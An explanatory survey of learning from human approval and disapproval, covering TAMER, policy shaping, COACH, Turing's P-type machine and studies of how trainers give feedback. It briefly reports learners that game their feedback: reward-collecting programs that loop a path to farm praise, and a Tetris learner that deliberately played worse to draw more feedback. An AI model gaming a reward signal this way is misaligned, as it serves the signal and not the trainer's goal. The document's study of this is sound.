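# Learning from a human operator's approval and disapproval

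## The basic loop: act, be judged, change

To train a program, a robot or a language model through approval and disapproval, a person watches what it does and signals "good" or "bad". The system then changes so that it does more of what earned approval and less of what earned disapproval. Nobody has to write out the correct behaviour in advance, and the person giving the signals needs no programming skill or detailed knowledge of how to do the task. Knox (2012), in *Learning from human-generated reward*, formalized this arrangement as "interactive shaping" and built TAMER, one of the better-known methods for it. The idea goes back to the first years of electronic computers.

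Suppose an assistant files email. When a message arrives, the assistant moves it to a folder, and its owner sees a notice ("moved to Receipts") with two buttons, good and bad. The owner is the *operator*, the person who watches and signals; papers also say trainer, teacher or user. The assistant is the *learner*, whose behaviour the signals change. The *state* is the information the assistant has when it files a message (sender, subject line, text), and moving the message to Receipts is an *action*. A *decision rule* links states to actions. It may be an explicit if-then rule, such as "if the sender is a shop, file under Receipts", an entry in a table, or a tendency spread over the weights of a neural network.

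The decision rules together make up the *policy*, usually written as the probability of each action in each state. For an order confirmation from a bookshop, the policy might assign 0.8 to Receipts, 0.15 to Inbox and 0.05 to Newsletters. The small probabilities are useful because a learner that always picks the same folder never gets a verdict on the others.

The *reward* is the signal turned into a number, such as +1 for good and −1 for bad. Because actions have later consequences, the learner also needs a *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later reward counts compared with immediate reward. At 0.9, a "good" that comes two steps from now is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of one that comes immediately. The filing assistant barely needs a discount factor, because each message is separate. A robot carrying a tray across a kitchen does need one, since its first steps are good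 only because of where they lead. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) gives the usual formal model, the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state after each action, a reward function and a discount factor.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner uses trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and a designer writes the reward function beforehand. In the simplest grid puzzles, the learner loses 1 for every step and gains 1 at the goal. An operator's feedback can replace that function or add to it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe some systems that use the operator's signals as the only reward and others that compute R′ = R + F, where R is the programmed reward and F is the reward the operator adds.

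The learner can also use the signals less directly, treating them as evidence about a reward function the operator has in mind, estimating that function, and then maximizing the estimate. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, adopt this view but acknowledge that there may be no true function to estimate, especially when the judgments are matters of taste and the person is inconsistent.

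### What a yes or no leaves out

Pressing "bad" on a misfiled message gives the learner *evaluative feedback*, which rates its action without specifying a better one. The owner could also respond in other ways, which would give the learner different information.

| Kind of feedback | What the owner does | What the learner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | Presses "bad" after the move to Receipts | A verdict on what it just did |
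| Comparison | Looks at two proposed filings and picks one | An order between two options, both possibly poor |
| Correction | Drags the message from Receipts to Tax | The right action for this message |
| Demonstration | Files fifty messages by hand while the assistant records | Right actions for many messages |
| Instruction | Types "anything from the accountant goes in Tax" | A rule that covers messages still to come |

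A verdict depends entirely on what the learner did, so a learner that never tries Tax will never hear "good" about it. A correction would name Tax whatever the learner did, because the message belongs there. Comparisons are more like verdicts than corrections. They are the usual feedback for training chatbots, but Metz and colleagues, whose final survey covered 141 papers, consider them a very limited way for people to express what they want.

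Metz and colleagues credit Jeon and colleagues with treating each kind of feedback as a choice the person makes from a set of options. This puts all five kinds on one scale, because one choice can convey more when the set is larger. The button offers two options. Dragging a message offers as many as there are folders, and a demonstration picks one sequence of actions out of every sequence the person could have performed.

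The mathematician Alan Turing had already noticed how little the button conveys in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He remarked that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information reaching the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He gave the example of a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, and who would end up very sore. He concluded that a teacher also needs "unemotional" channels, such as orders in some language, which would greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments required.

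The filing assistant falls short of Turing's ceiling. Suppose there are eight folders and the assistant has no idea which one is right for the accountant's letters. Three yes-or-no questions that each halved the list would identify it. But the owner can only judge folders the assistant tries, so each "bad" rules out only one folder, and it takes 4.5 filings on average to reach the first "good". The owner could give the same information by dragging one letter into the right folder.

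Learning is harder when the learner doesn't know what the verdict was about. Suppose the assistant moves the accountant's letter to Receipts, marks it as read and deletes an attachment it already has on file. The owner presses "bad". The folder may have been wrong, or the deletion, or the owner may have wanted to see the letter before it left the inbox. Even if the folder was the problem, the assistant can't tell from the press why it was wrong or what would have been better. Perhaps nothing from the accountant belongs in Receipts, or perhaps only letters about tax are out of place there. "Good" is ambiguous too, since the owner may press it for an acceptable filing when a better folder was available. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi add that a human response always comes after the action, and may refer to a single moment or to the whole stretch of behaviour leading up to it.

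The evidence on whether corrections are better is mixed. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the language model behind a personal assistant on whatever came back after each of its actions. A second model scored each action +1, −1 or 0. When the user's reply contained a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the second model also wrote a short hint, and training then moved the assistant towards the answer it would have given if it had seen the hint.

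Another language model played three users: a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the assistant's first reply satisfied the user three sessions in a row. When all three users trained one shared model, this took an average of 14.1 sessions with verdicts alone, 29.7 with corrections alone, and 10.3 with both.

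Their explanation is that verdicts are more frequent than corrections. Every judged turn yields a verdict, but many replies ("thanks, looks good") contain no correction. That seems right but incomplete, because the preferences in the test were also unusually easy to learn from a yes-or-no signal. The program counted a grading as "detailed" if it had at least 100 tokens (word fragments), and a comment as "friendly" if it contained stock phrases like "well done!". A learner can produce features like these by chance and then have them confirmed by a verdict. A real owner's preferences about tax letters might be harder to learn this way.

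### Turing's pleasure-pain machine

The whole loop fits into a table of five lines. In 1948 Turing wrote a report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, "Intelligent Machinery", which attracted little discussion even after its printing twenty years later. In it he designed what he called a P-type machine. It has a list of states, an action for each state, and two special input lines, one for pleasure and one for pain. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, simplify his example to this:

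| State | Control entry | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | A |
| 2 | D0 | B |
| 3 | T1 | B |
| 4 | U | A |
| 5 | D1 | B |

Training determines the order of the actions but doesn't change the actions themselves. It does this through the control entry, a 0 or a 1, which determines the next state. The machine doubles the number of its present state, adds 1 if the entry is a 1, then divides by 5 and takes the remainder. The letter in front shows whether the entry is definite (D), tentative (T) or uncertain (U, meaning there is no entry yet).

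Suppose the machine starts in state 2. It performs B, and the definite 0 sends it to state 4, where it performs A. State 4 has no entry, so the machine picks a digit at random, say 0, and writes it in as tentative. That 0 sends it to state 3 (twice 4 is 8, and 8 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 3). In state 3 it performs B, and the tentative 1 sends it back to state 2. If nobody interferes, the machine will repeat B, A, B indefinitely.

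The trainer can send pleasure or pain at any time. Pleasure turns every T in the table into a D, and pain turns every T back into a U. So if the trainer likes the pattern B, A, B and sends pleasure, the entries for states 3 and 4 become permanent. If the trainer sends pain instead, both entries vanish, and the machine picks again the next time it reaches state 4. If it picks a 1 this time, the sum is 9 and the remainder is 4, so the machine stays in state 4 and repeats A until the next pain.

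This is a complete learner in the sense used here, because it has states, actions, decision rules and a way for an operator's verdict to rewrite them. It also has two faults that better designs have had to deal with ever since. First, pain arriving just after the random choice in state 4 also erases the tentative entry for state 3, even though that entry had played no part in the run so far. Working out which decisions deserve the blame is the problem of *credit assignment*. Second, approval is irreversible. Pain erases only tentative entries, so once pleasure has fixed the loop through states 2, 4 and 3, a trainer who approved too early cannot undo it.

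Working on paper, Turing trained a P-type machine with an added memory tape until it became a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation. But the training required a good deal of intelligence from the trainer, and he found the method "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was too unlike teaching a child. Copeland and Proudfoot argue that later training procedures succeeded because they used numerical weights, which a program can raise or lower a little at each step, so that the system converges smoothly on the desired behaviour. They contrast weights with the two-way switches in another of Turing's designs, but the contrast applies equally to the P-type machine, because an entry in its five-line table is blank, provisional or permanent and cannot become slightly more likely.

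### Finding the fault and mending it

Turing's machine runs two jobs together that are worth separating. Something has to decide which rule to hold responsible for a verdict, and something has to change that rule. Bundy, Silver and Plummer (1985), in *An Analytical Comparison of Some Rule-Learning Programs*, found this division in five programs that had little else in common on the surface. One learned to bet at draw poker, another to produce simple English sentences, a third to solve integrals. All five repeated the same two steps until their rules were satisfactory: identify a fault in a rule, then modify the rule to remove it. Bundy and colleagues use the name *critic* for the part that finds the fault and *modifier* for the part that mends it. (In reinforcement learning "critic" usually means something narrower, a component that estimates how much reward to expect.)

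The critic must give the modifier three pieces of information: which rule was involved, what the situation was when it fired, and what type of case it was. The rule may have worked, fired when it should not have (an *error of commission*), or failed to fire when it should have (an *error of omission*). When the assistant puts a shop's sale flyer in Receipts, the shop rule has made an error of commission, and some rule about newsletters has made an error of omission. Bundy and colleagues point out that fixing the first will in time fix the second, because as each wrong rule stops firing, the next candidate can fire, until the right one does. This works only if the right rule is already in the set; otherwise the program has to create it.

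In most of these programs, the critic could compare what the rules did with an "ideal trace", a record of which rules should have fired and in what order, and look for the first difference. An operator with two buttons provides no such record. The operator usually cannot find the faulty rule by inspection either, because, as Turing observed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The problem is harder with neural networks, which have no single faulty rule to find. In these networks, one calculation both estimates how much each weight contributed to the judged action and adjusts all the weights accordingly.

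Once a rule has been singled out, a modifier can change it in four ways. Two change its *strength*, a number that governs how often the rule is chosen when several rules apply, and two change the range of situations it covers.

- Strengthen: after a "good", the shop rule wins more often against its rivals.
- Weaken: after a "bad", it wins less often. AMBER, the sentence-producing program, lowered the priority of a faulty rule in this way, and could detect the same fault several times before the rule finally stopped winning.
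- Narrow: the rule gains a *condition*, one more test in its "if" part, and becomes "if the sender is a shop and the message has an order number, file under Receipts". Another name for this is *specialization*.
- Widen: the rule loses a condition or gets a looser one, so that "shop" becomes "shop or airline". This is *generalization*, and the programs based it on cases where the rule had worked.

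A learner can respond to a single "bad" by either weakening the rule it used or narrowing it. If the shop rule is right for nine messages out of ten, weakening it until it loses to the newsletter rule fixes the one mistake but spoils the nine successes. Narrowing it keeps the nine, provided the learner can represent a feature, such as the order number, that was present when the rule worked and absent when it failed.

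## How people give approval and disapproval

A learner that weakens or narrows a rule after "bad" treats that signal as a judgment on what it has just done. That works best if the same action in the same situation gets the same verdict every time, apart from slips. In experiments, people mostly aren't this consistent.

### One step, three verdicts

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, the participant set a slider whose options were, in order, a mild electric shock, scolding, doing nothing, praise and treats. The researchers coded the settings from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at zero.

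Before training, participants learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but made a detour, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them. Each participant then trained the dog for three runs. In the first two, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog made the detour, so all three groups judged the same first step.

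| The dog's first two runs | Mean verdict on the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright: the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: the shortest clean route | −10.8 | −18 |

The step can't explain the difference, because the dog made the same move from the same square each time and only its earlier behavior differed. People who had twice watched it walk through the green squares tended to praise the detour as progress, while people who had already seen the detour, or something better, tended to scold the dog. The "bad" group differed reliably from each of the others (p < 0.01), but the "alright" and "good" groups did not differ detectably from each other.

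MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than what the learner would do on average in the same situation. The advantage is A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Q(s,a) is the discounted reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q over all available actions, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each one. Suppose the shortest route is worth 10, the detour 6 and the walk through the green squares 0. The detour then has an advantage of about +6 for a dog that nearly always walks through the green squares, but about −4 for a dog that nearly always takes the shortest route.

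The account fits badly for a dog that always makes the detour, because the advantage is zero but that group's average was −18.3. These people knew that a shorter route existed and seem to have judged the dog against it. Irritation may also have contributed, since the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance and anyone who scolded the detour in the first two runs then watched the dog make it again. The safest reading is that people judge a step partly against the learner's past and partly against the goal. An operator whose goal has not changed may therefore say "good" to a detour today and "bad" to the same detour next week.

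### Messages rather than payments

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked what people think they are doing when they reward a learner. A teacher might intend a reward as something the learner should try to collect as often as possible, or as a message that the learner's last step was the right one.

Treating praise as a message and treating it as a reward lead to different behavior when a task has several steps. Suppose an owner praises every step a dog takes along a path towards the house. The dog learns to walk to the house if it treats the praise as a message, but if it tries to collect praise, it learns to walk up and down the path, because going back lets it earn the same praise again. An owner who thought of praise as a reward would have to set the amounts so that the dog gained nothing by repeating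 the path.

In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 single steps on a nine-square grid with a path, a garden and a house. Each step was taken by a different dog, so no dog had a history of earlier steps. For 36 of the 39 participants, the feedback would have given a net positive reward for at least one circuit, a walk that returns to its starting square. To work this out, Ho and colleagues used the participants' own opinions, asking, for instance, whether a dog would rather have two scoldings and two praises or nothing at all (25 of 39 chose the scoldings and praises). The largest circuit, six steps through the garden and back to the start, had an average net reward of 1.20, on a scale where the biggest single reward was 1.

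People may think of a biscuit as a reward and "good dog" as a message. To test this, Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a scale with only verbal feedback. Almost as many people in the verbal group (35) as in the physical group (36) created a loop of actions that the dog could repeat for a net gain in reward.

These results could still reflect an oversight, since few people think about circuits while rating one step at a time. A later experiment makes that less likely. In it, 180 people spent ten "game days" training dogs that did respond to them. Some dogs ran programs that collected reward, and others ran programs that tried to infer which behaviour the trainer wanted. People taught both types to stay on the path, but only the inferring dogs learned to enter the house consistently. The collecting dogs exploited the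 praise for walking on the path. Their trainers could see this but still gave them no less praise for the steps along the way. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment twice with 180 new people each time, once without the dogs' random exploratory moves and once with preschool children in place of dogs. People again struggled to teach the reward-collecting programs.

This is strong evidence that people don't design incentives, but weaker evidence that they all mean the same thing by their feedback. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 participants rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the researchers had predicted. Another 16 rewarded nearly any step that landed on the path, even one in the wrong direction. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching the learner to stay on the path first and to reach the house later. A learner that took their approval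 to mean "correct step" would get the direction wrong.

People may also care less about the size of a reward or punishment than about whether one is given. The slider in the first experiment was continuous, yet 79% of the answers fell almost exactly on its five labelled marks. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, as long as it communicates something. People also expect learning to depend on how easily the learner can work out what the punishment meant.

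### Praise for things that haven't happened yet

Some messages concern the future. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move around a kitchen and pick up, put down or use objects, which allowed about 10,000 possible states. At any moment the trainer could drag the mouse to send a value between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show what the message was about. All but one succeeded.

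The instructions described these signals as feedback, but 15 of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it stood empty on the shelf. No reward is due at that point in any correct sequence of steps, so Thomaz and colleagues interpreted these signals as hints to pick the object up next. For eight people, fewer than half of the object signals concerned the object Sophie had last used. The learning program could not represent hints, so it credited the reward to whatever Sophie had just done. In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) then modified the robot to accept guidance, and a second user study showed significant improvements in its learning.

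The kitchen study is also a standard reference for *praise bias*. On average, 69.8% of the signals were positive. Sophie's success can't fully explain this, because most participants were already giving more praise than blame in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, and several participants said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from praise. They also suggest that people may have stopped giving blame because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it. Later work at least partly supports the encouragement explanation, because trainers who had a separate button for encouragement used the evaluative channel less for encouragement.

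*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar bias toward approval in a different task. Ten people pressed "yes" or "no" while a simulated car learned to climb a hill. On average, 66.22% of their verdicts were positive, and the lowest share for any one person was 57%.

People may judge fairly evenly but voice only some of their judgments. In both of these studies the trainer could stay silent. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, participants had to answer before the next trial began, and they saw every possible step once. Their average answer was −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, with no detectable lean towards praise. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and many of the steps in Ho's grid were mistakes by design. But it fits Bignold and colleagues' view that people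 comment more readily on actions they consider correct, which would mean that trainers sometimes stay silent when they disapprove.

### Signals that arrive late

People also need time to react. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event the person has in mind. Their physical robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a button press would refer to a decision made 6 to 24 decisions earlier. The filing assistant from the previous section doesn't have this problem, because its notice identifies the message and waits for a response.

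Bignold and colleagues' study suggests how much a delay can reduce the accuracy of feedback. The task was to get a car up a hill. Its engine was too weak to drive straight up, so it had to rock back and forth to build up speed. Ten people judged the car's last action, and another ten recommended its next one, left or right. Everyone was told the best strategy beforehand and had half a second per step to respond, though they could adjust this time. The recommendations were correct about twice as often as the judgments.

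The researchers attribute the difference in accuracy between recommendations and verdicts to late responses. "Go left" is usually still good advice one step late, because the best direction rarely changes from one moment to the next, but a late "no" applies to a different action, which an untrained car has chosen more or less at random. The errors fit this explanation, since wrong recommendations clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes, while wrong verdicts showed no clear pattern. But Bignold and colleagues acknowledge that judging may also be harder than recommending under time pressure, since someone who recommends can follow a rule without watching each choice the car makes. With ten people per group and one session each, the study was too small to show how much each cause contributed.

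A learner could correct for a constant delay by crediting each signal to an earlier action, but that would not help with Sophie's trainers, who sometimes gave signals before the robot acted.

### Why feedback tapers off

Outside the laboratory, operators can also stop giving feedback. Charles Isbell and colleagues let the users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, train a program called Cobot by rewarding or punishing it. Cobot used reinforcement learning to learn which unprompted actions individuals and the community would find useful or amusing. Its builders preferred this to hand-written rules, which they expected to become outdated quickly. With so many voluntary trainers, a drop in feedback would be hard to interpret, because users might be bored with the program, be content with it, or have come to expect more from it.

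Several studies have reported that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, Akalin and Loutfi (2021) attribute this to boredom or fatigue. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that it would also happen if people judged each action against the learner's usual behaviour. Once the learner nearly always chooses an action, that action is no better than its usual behaviour, so the trainer has no reason to praise it.

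The explanations predict different reactions to a new mistake. A tired operator lets it pass, while a satisfied operator, who had stopped praising because all was well, objects. An operator with rising standards may object even without a new mistake, because an action that was acceptable last week no longer is. The virtual-dog study favours rising standards, at least over short periods, because its groups differed in the sign of their feedback after only two runs, and tiredness doesn't turn praise into scolding.

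Ho and colleagues also studied longer periods by having people train a single dog whose improvement they had programmed in advance. One group of 37 people trained it for 8 game days, and another group of 41 for 13. Praise for correct steps along the way fell by roughly 0.03 to 0.05 a day, but after seven perfect days in a row it was still about 0.43, slightly below the 0.5 mark for "good dog". On the advantage account, it should have been close to zero by then. The participants had noticed the improvement, since their ratings of the dog's ability closely matched its true ability in both versions (average correlations of 0.95 and 0.93). They seem to have kept praising the dog for steps it had already learned. Fatigue may also explain some of the decline, because although the program required an answer at every step, a bored participant could leave the slider in the middle, at "do nothing".

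In the kitchen study, the number of feedback signals per action rose over the first three quarters of training, and for many people it approached or passed one. Thomaz and colleagues had expected a decline, based on earlier work. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realized it was helping, even though Sophie didn't react at once. Many of the same people stopped clicking on individual objects because this "did not seem to be working". They were right, since the program treated those clicks like any other signal. So people may also give less feedback because they have concluded, correctly or not, that it has no effect.

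### Keeping operators engaged

If visible effects keep people giving feedback, showing them what their feedback does should help. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, tested this with 51 people who trained a program to play Tetris. They compared the plain training screen with two versions that added a bar graph. One graph showed how well the program was playing compared with its earlier games. The other showed how uncertain the program was about each move.

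Both graphs made people train longer and give more feedback, and the uncertainty graph produced the most feedback. But only the performance graph led to better play. The program played worse with the uncertainty graph than with the plain screen. Li and colleagues explain this with a maxim from management research, "you get what you measure", which is consistent with how they calculated uncertainty. The program counted as certain about a position if it had received feedback in similar ones, whether or not that feedback was good, so a trainer could shrink the uncertainty bar just by pressing a feedback button.

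Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the program deliberately chose moves it rated as worse whenever the trainer's feedback became sparse. People gave more feedback in this experiment too, but the program also performed worse than one that always played its best move. Counting button presses is therefore a poor way to measure engagement.

Research cited by Bignold and colleagues found that a stream of questions from the learner can also bore and frustrate people, some of whom reported that they "turn their brain off". Letting people recommend actions may work better. In the hill-climbing task, people who recommended actions did so on more than twice as many steps as those who gave verdicts. Akalin and Loutfi mention experiments with a robot called Leonardo in which trainers waited for it to make eye contact before they went on teaching, because they took this as a sign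 that it was ready.

### Real people and simulated ones

Many learning methods have never been tested under these conditions. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of preference-learning research from 2012 to 2024, written by two of the same researchers. According to the review, fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than their authors. The usual substitute is a simulated operator, a program that computes its verdicts from the task's built-in score. A basic simulated operator always responds on time, doesn't lose interest or try to encourage the learner, and gives the same step the same verdict regardless of the learner's earlier behavior.

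Kharyal and colleagues tested their method on only eight people. Each rated 100 recorded clips of a simulated robot in one or both of two tasks, and could choose how many grades to use. Some used 4 grades and others 12, and some gave a grade to only one clip. They often gave different grades to clips with nearly the same built-in score. A simulated operator would not do that, but it isn't necessarily an error, since a person may care about something the score doesn't measure. The raters found the work easy, with an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

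The robots trained on these ratings did only slightly worse than robots trained on simulated ones. This is encouraging for training on rated recordings, but live training is harder. The clips were fixed in advance, so the raters weren't watching a learner improve in response to their ratings and had no reason to hint at what it should do next. The method also suits inconsistent raters, because it uses only the order of the grades and ignores the distances between them, so one person's "good" doesn't have to mean the same as another's.

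## Making a rule stronger or weaker

When the filing assistant puts a letter from the accountant in Receipts and its owner presses "bad", the simplest correction is to make Receipts less likely for similar letters. The designer still has to decide how much less likely to make it and which folders to make more likely. Both decisions depend on whether the designer treats the press as a number for the learner to predict, a fallible vote on whether Receipts is right, or a comment on how Receipts compares with what the assistant usually does. Researchers built a method on each of these interpretations between 2009 and 2017.

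### A signal to predict

TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009) presented in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, learns to predict the operator's signal. For each state s and action a, it keeps an estimate Ĥ(s,a) of the number the operator would give. When a signal h arrives, it calculates

error = h − Ĥ(s,a)

and adds a fraction of that error, the *step size*, to the estimate. In each new state it takes the action with the highest estimate.

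Suppose the estimates for the accountant's letters are 0.6 for Receipts, 0.2 for Tax and 0 for Newsletters, and the step size is 0.2. The owner presses "bad", which counts as −1. The error is −1.6, so the estimate for Receipts falls by 0.32 to 0.28. Receipts is still highest, so the next letter goes there too. A second "bad" gives an error of −1.28 and lowers the estimate to about 0.02. Tax is now highest, so the assistant tries it, although the owner has given no feedback on Tax. Knox and Stone found that switching actions in this way gave the learner enough variety in their tasks without random moves. They add that it fails when the trainer doesn't know about a good action or can't tell how good it is.

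Tetris has far too many positions for a separate estimate in each, so Knox and Stone described every move by a list of features and gave each feature a weight. The prediction is the weighted sum of the features, and the update is

weights ← weights + step size × error × features.

One verdict therefore also changes the predictions for other moves with similar features.

TAMER does not add up future signals, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) defend this in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* by conjecturing that trainers already take an action's consequences into account when they judge it. In checkers, for example, a trainer may disapprove of a move that loses no pieces because it will lead to trouble later. They also observe that trainers usually accept a range of policies rather than having one exact policy in mind. That range may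 widen if trainers get bored or narrow if the learner does better than they expected.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris with two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. After each person had done two practice runs, their learners cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game of the third run. Knox and Stone compared this with earlier learning programs. One cleared 5 lines in its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games, and the others were still near zero after 100 games or more. But some of those programs went on to play far better. A genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games, while most of TAMER's trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their learner further.

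The results were less dramatic when another 19 people trained a simulated car to climb a hill. On average, their TAMER learners did better than a standard reinforcement learner for the first five attempts and about as well after that. The learners trained by the five worst trainers ended up somewhat behind the standard learner. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

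### A vote on what is right

TAMER needs a number, but an owner with two buttons has only said yes or no. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues treated each press as a label, "right" or "wrong", that is correct with probability C. They call C the *consistency* of the feedback. For each action in each state, the learner keeps only D, the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals. The chance that the action is right is then

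C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D).

The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds. Suppose the action is equally likely to be right or wrong before any feedback. The operator says "good" to a right action with probability C and to a wrong one with probability 1 − C, so each "good" multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), and each "bad" divides them by the same factor. At C = 0.8 that factor is 4. Two more approvals than disapprovals give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, while one net disapproval gives odds of 1 to 4, or 0.20. With a careless operator whose C is 0.55, the factor is about 1.22, and the learner needs 14 net approvals to reach 0.94.

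This version allows several actions to be right at once. For their tests, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the operator had exactly one right action in mind, so evidence against one action counts in favour of the others. Their learner also received an ordinary programmed reward and used it to estimate how likely each action was to be best. It multiplied these probabilities by those from the operator's feedback and rescaled the results to add up to 1. If an assistant's own experience gives probabilities of 0.70 for Receipts, 0.20 for Tax and 0.10 for Newsletters, one "bad" for Receipts at C = 0.8 changes them to 0.37, 0.42 and 0.21.

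Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping with a simulated operator on small versions of the arcade games Pac-Man and Frogger. They measured how much more reward it gained than a learner with no feedback, as a share of the maximum possible. When the operator gave a correct verdict after every move, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of three methods that turned the verdicts into rewards scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the operator judged only half the moves, and 80% of the verdicts were correct, policy shaping still did better in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but did worse in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25).

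The designer must also choose a value for C. When the true consistency was 0.8 and the learner assumed 0.55, the feedback had almost no effect. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that too high a value can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare. This can happen because, at C = 1, the formula treats a single press as proof that an action is right or wrong.

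A more basic problem is that the formula treats every mistaken verdict as random error, whereas the people who trained the virtual dog judged the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. Suppose an operator approves an action three times while the learner is poor, then disapproves of it three times once the learner has improved. D returns to 0 and the probability to 0.5, their values before any feedback. TAMER gives more weight to recent signals. With a step size of 0.2 and a starting estimate of 0, the same six signals leave its estimate at about −0.24, which is closer to the operator's current view.

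### A comment on the usual behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues designed a method for operators who judge in this way. They named it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, and it takes the signal f as an estimate of the action's advantage. COACH keeps no predictions of what the operator will say. It stores a preference θ for each action and turns the preferences into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which makes each probability proportional to e^θ. After a signal, it changes the preferences by

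Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a),

where α is the step size, π(s,a) is the probability of the action it took, and ∇π(s,a) says how that probability responds to a small change in each preference. Dividing by π(s,a) makes up for the fact that the operator rarely sees, and so rarely judges, an unlikely action. For a softmax policy in a single state, the rule comes down to two steps:

- The preference for the judged action changes by α × f × (1 − its probability).
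- The preference for every other action changes by −α × f × (that action's own probability).

MacGlashan and colleagues built the method on an existing mathematical result. If the signals equal the advantage on average, the updates on average follow the slope of expected discounted reward, so the policy settles at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. To give exactly these signals, the trainer would have to see the learner's policy directly, but in practice trainers can only estimate it by watching the learner act.

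COACH also works when the trainer gradually gives less praise as the learner improves. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, this means less work for the trainer, and nobody has to declare when training ends and normal use begins.

### Where the lost probability goes

If one action becomes less likely, others must become more likely. COACH's rule divides the lost probability in a way that can surprise the operator. Suppose the assistant's policy for the accountant's letters again has probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the step size is 1, and "bad" counts as −1.

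| | Receipts | Tax | Newsletters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After "bad" for Receipts | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| After "bad" for Newsletters | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Disapproving of Receipts lowers the preference for it by 0.3 and raises the preferences for Tax and Newsletters by 0.2 and 0.1. Tax and Newsletters both become more likely, as the owner would expect.

Disapproving of Newsletters makes Receipts more likely and Tax less likely. The preference for Newsletters falls by 0.9, while the preferences for Receipts and Tax rise by 0.7 and 0.2, in proportion to how likely each already was. Softmax depends only on the differences between preferences, so Tax becomes less likely because its preference rises less than that of Receipts. More than two fifths of the probability Receipts gains comes from Tax. If Tax is the right folder, the owner has made it less likely by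 correctly rejecting Newsletters.

A single verdict can move the rule the wrong way, but over many letters the rule moves in the right direction on average, as long as the owner judges every filing. Suppose Tax always earns +1 and the other two folders always earn −1. The average change in preference, weighted by how often the assistant picks each folder, is −0.28 for Receipts, +0.32 for Tax and −0.04 for Newsletters. An owner who gives only a few verdicts may not see this average improvement.

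The update rule causes this side effect, not disapproval itself. In policy shaping with C = 0.8, one "bad" for Newsletters gives roughly 0.76, 0.22 and 0.03, because the two remaining folders keep their ratio of 7 to 2. COACH can avoid it too. For their physical robot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant that adjusts the preferences directly, which they say conveys the trainer's wishes faster. Lowering only the preference for Newsletters by 1 gives 0.75, 0.21 and 0.04.

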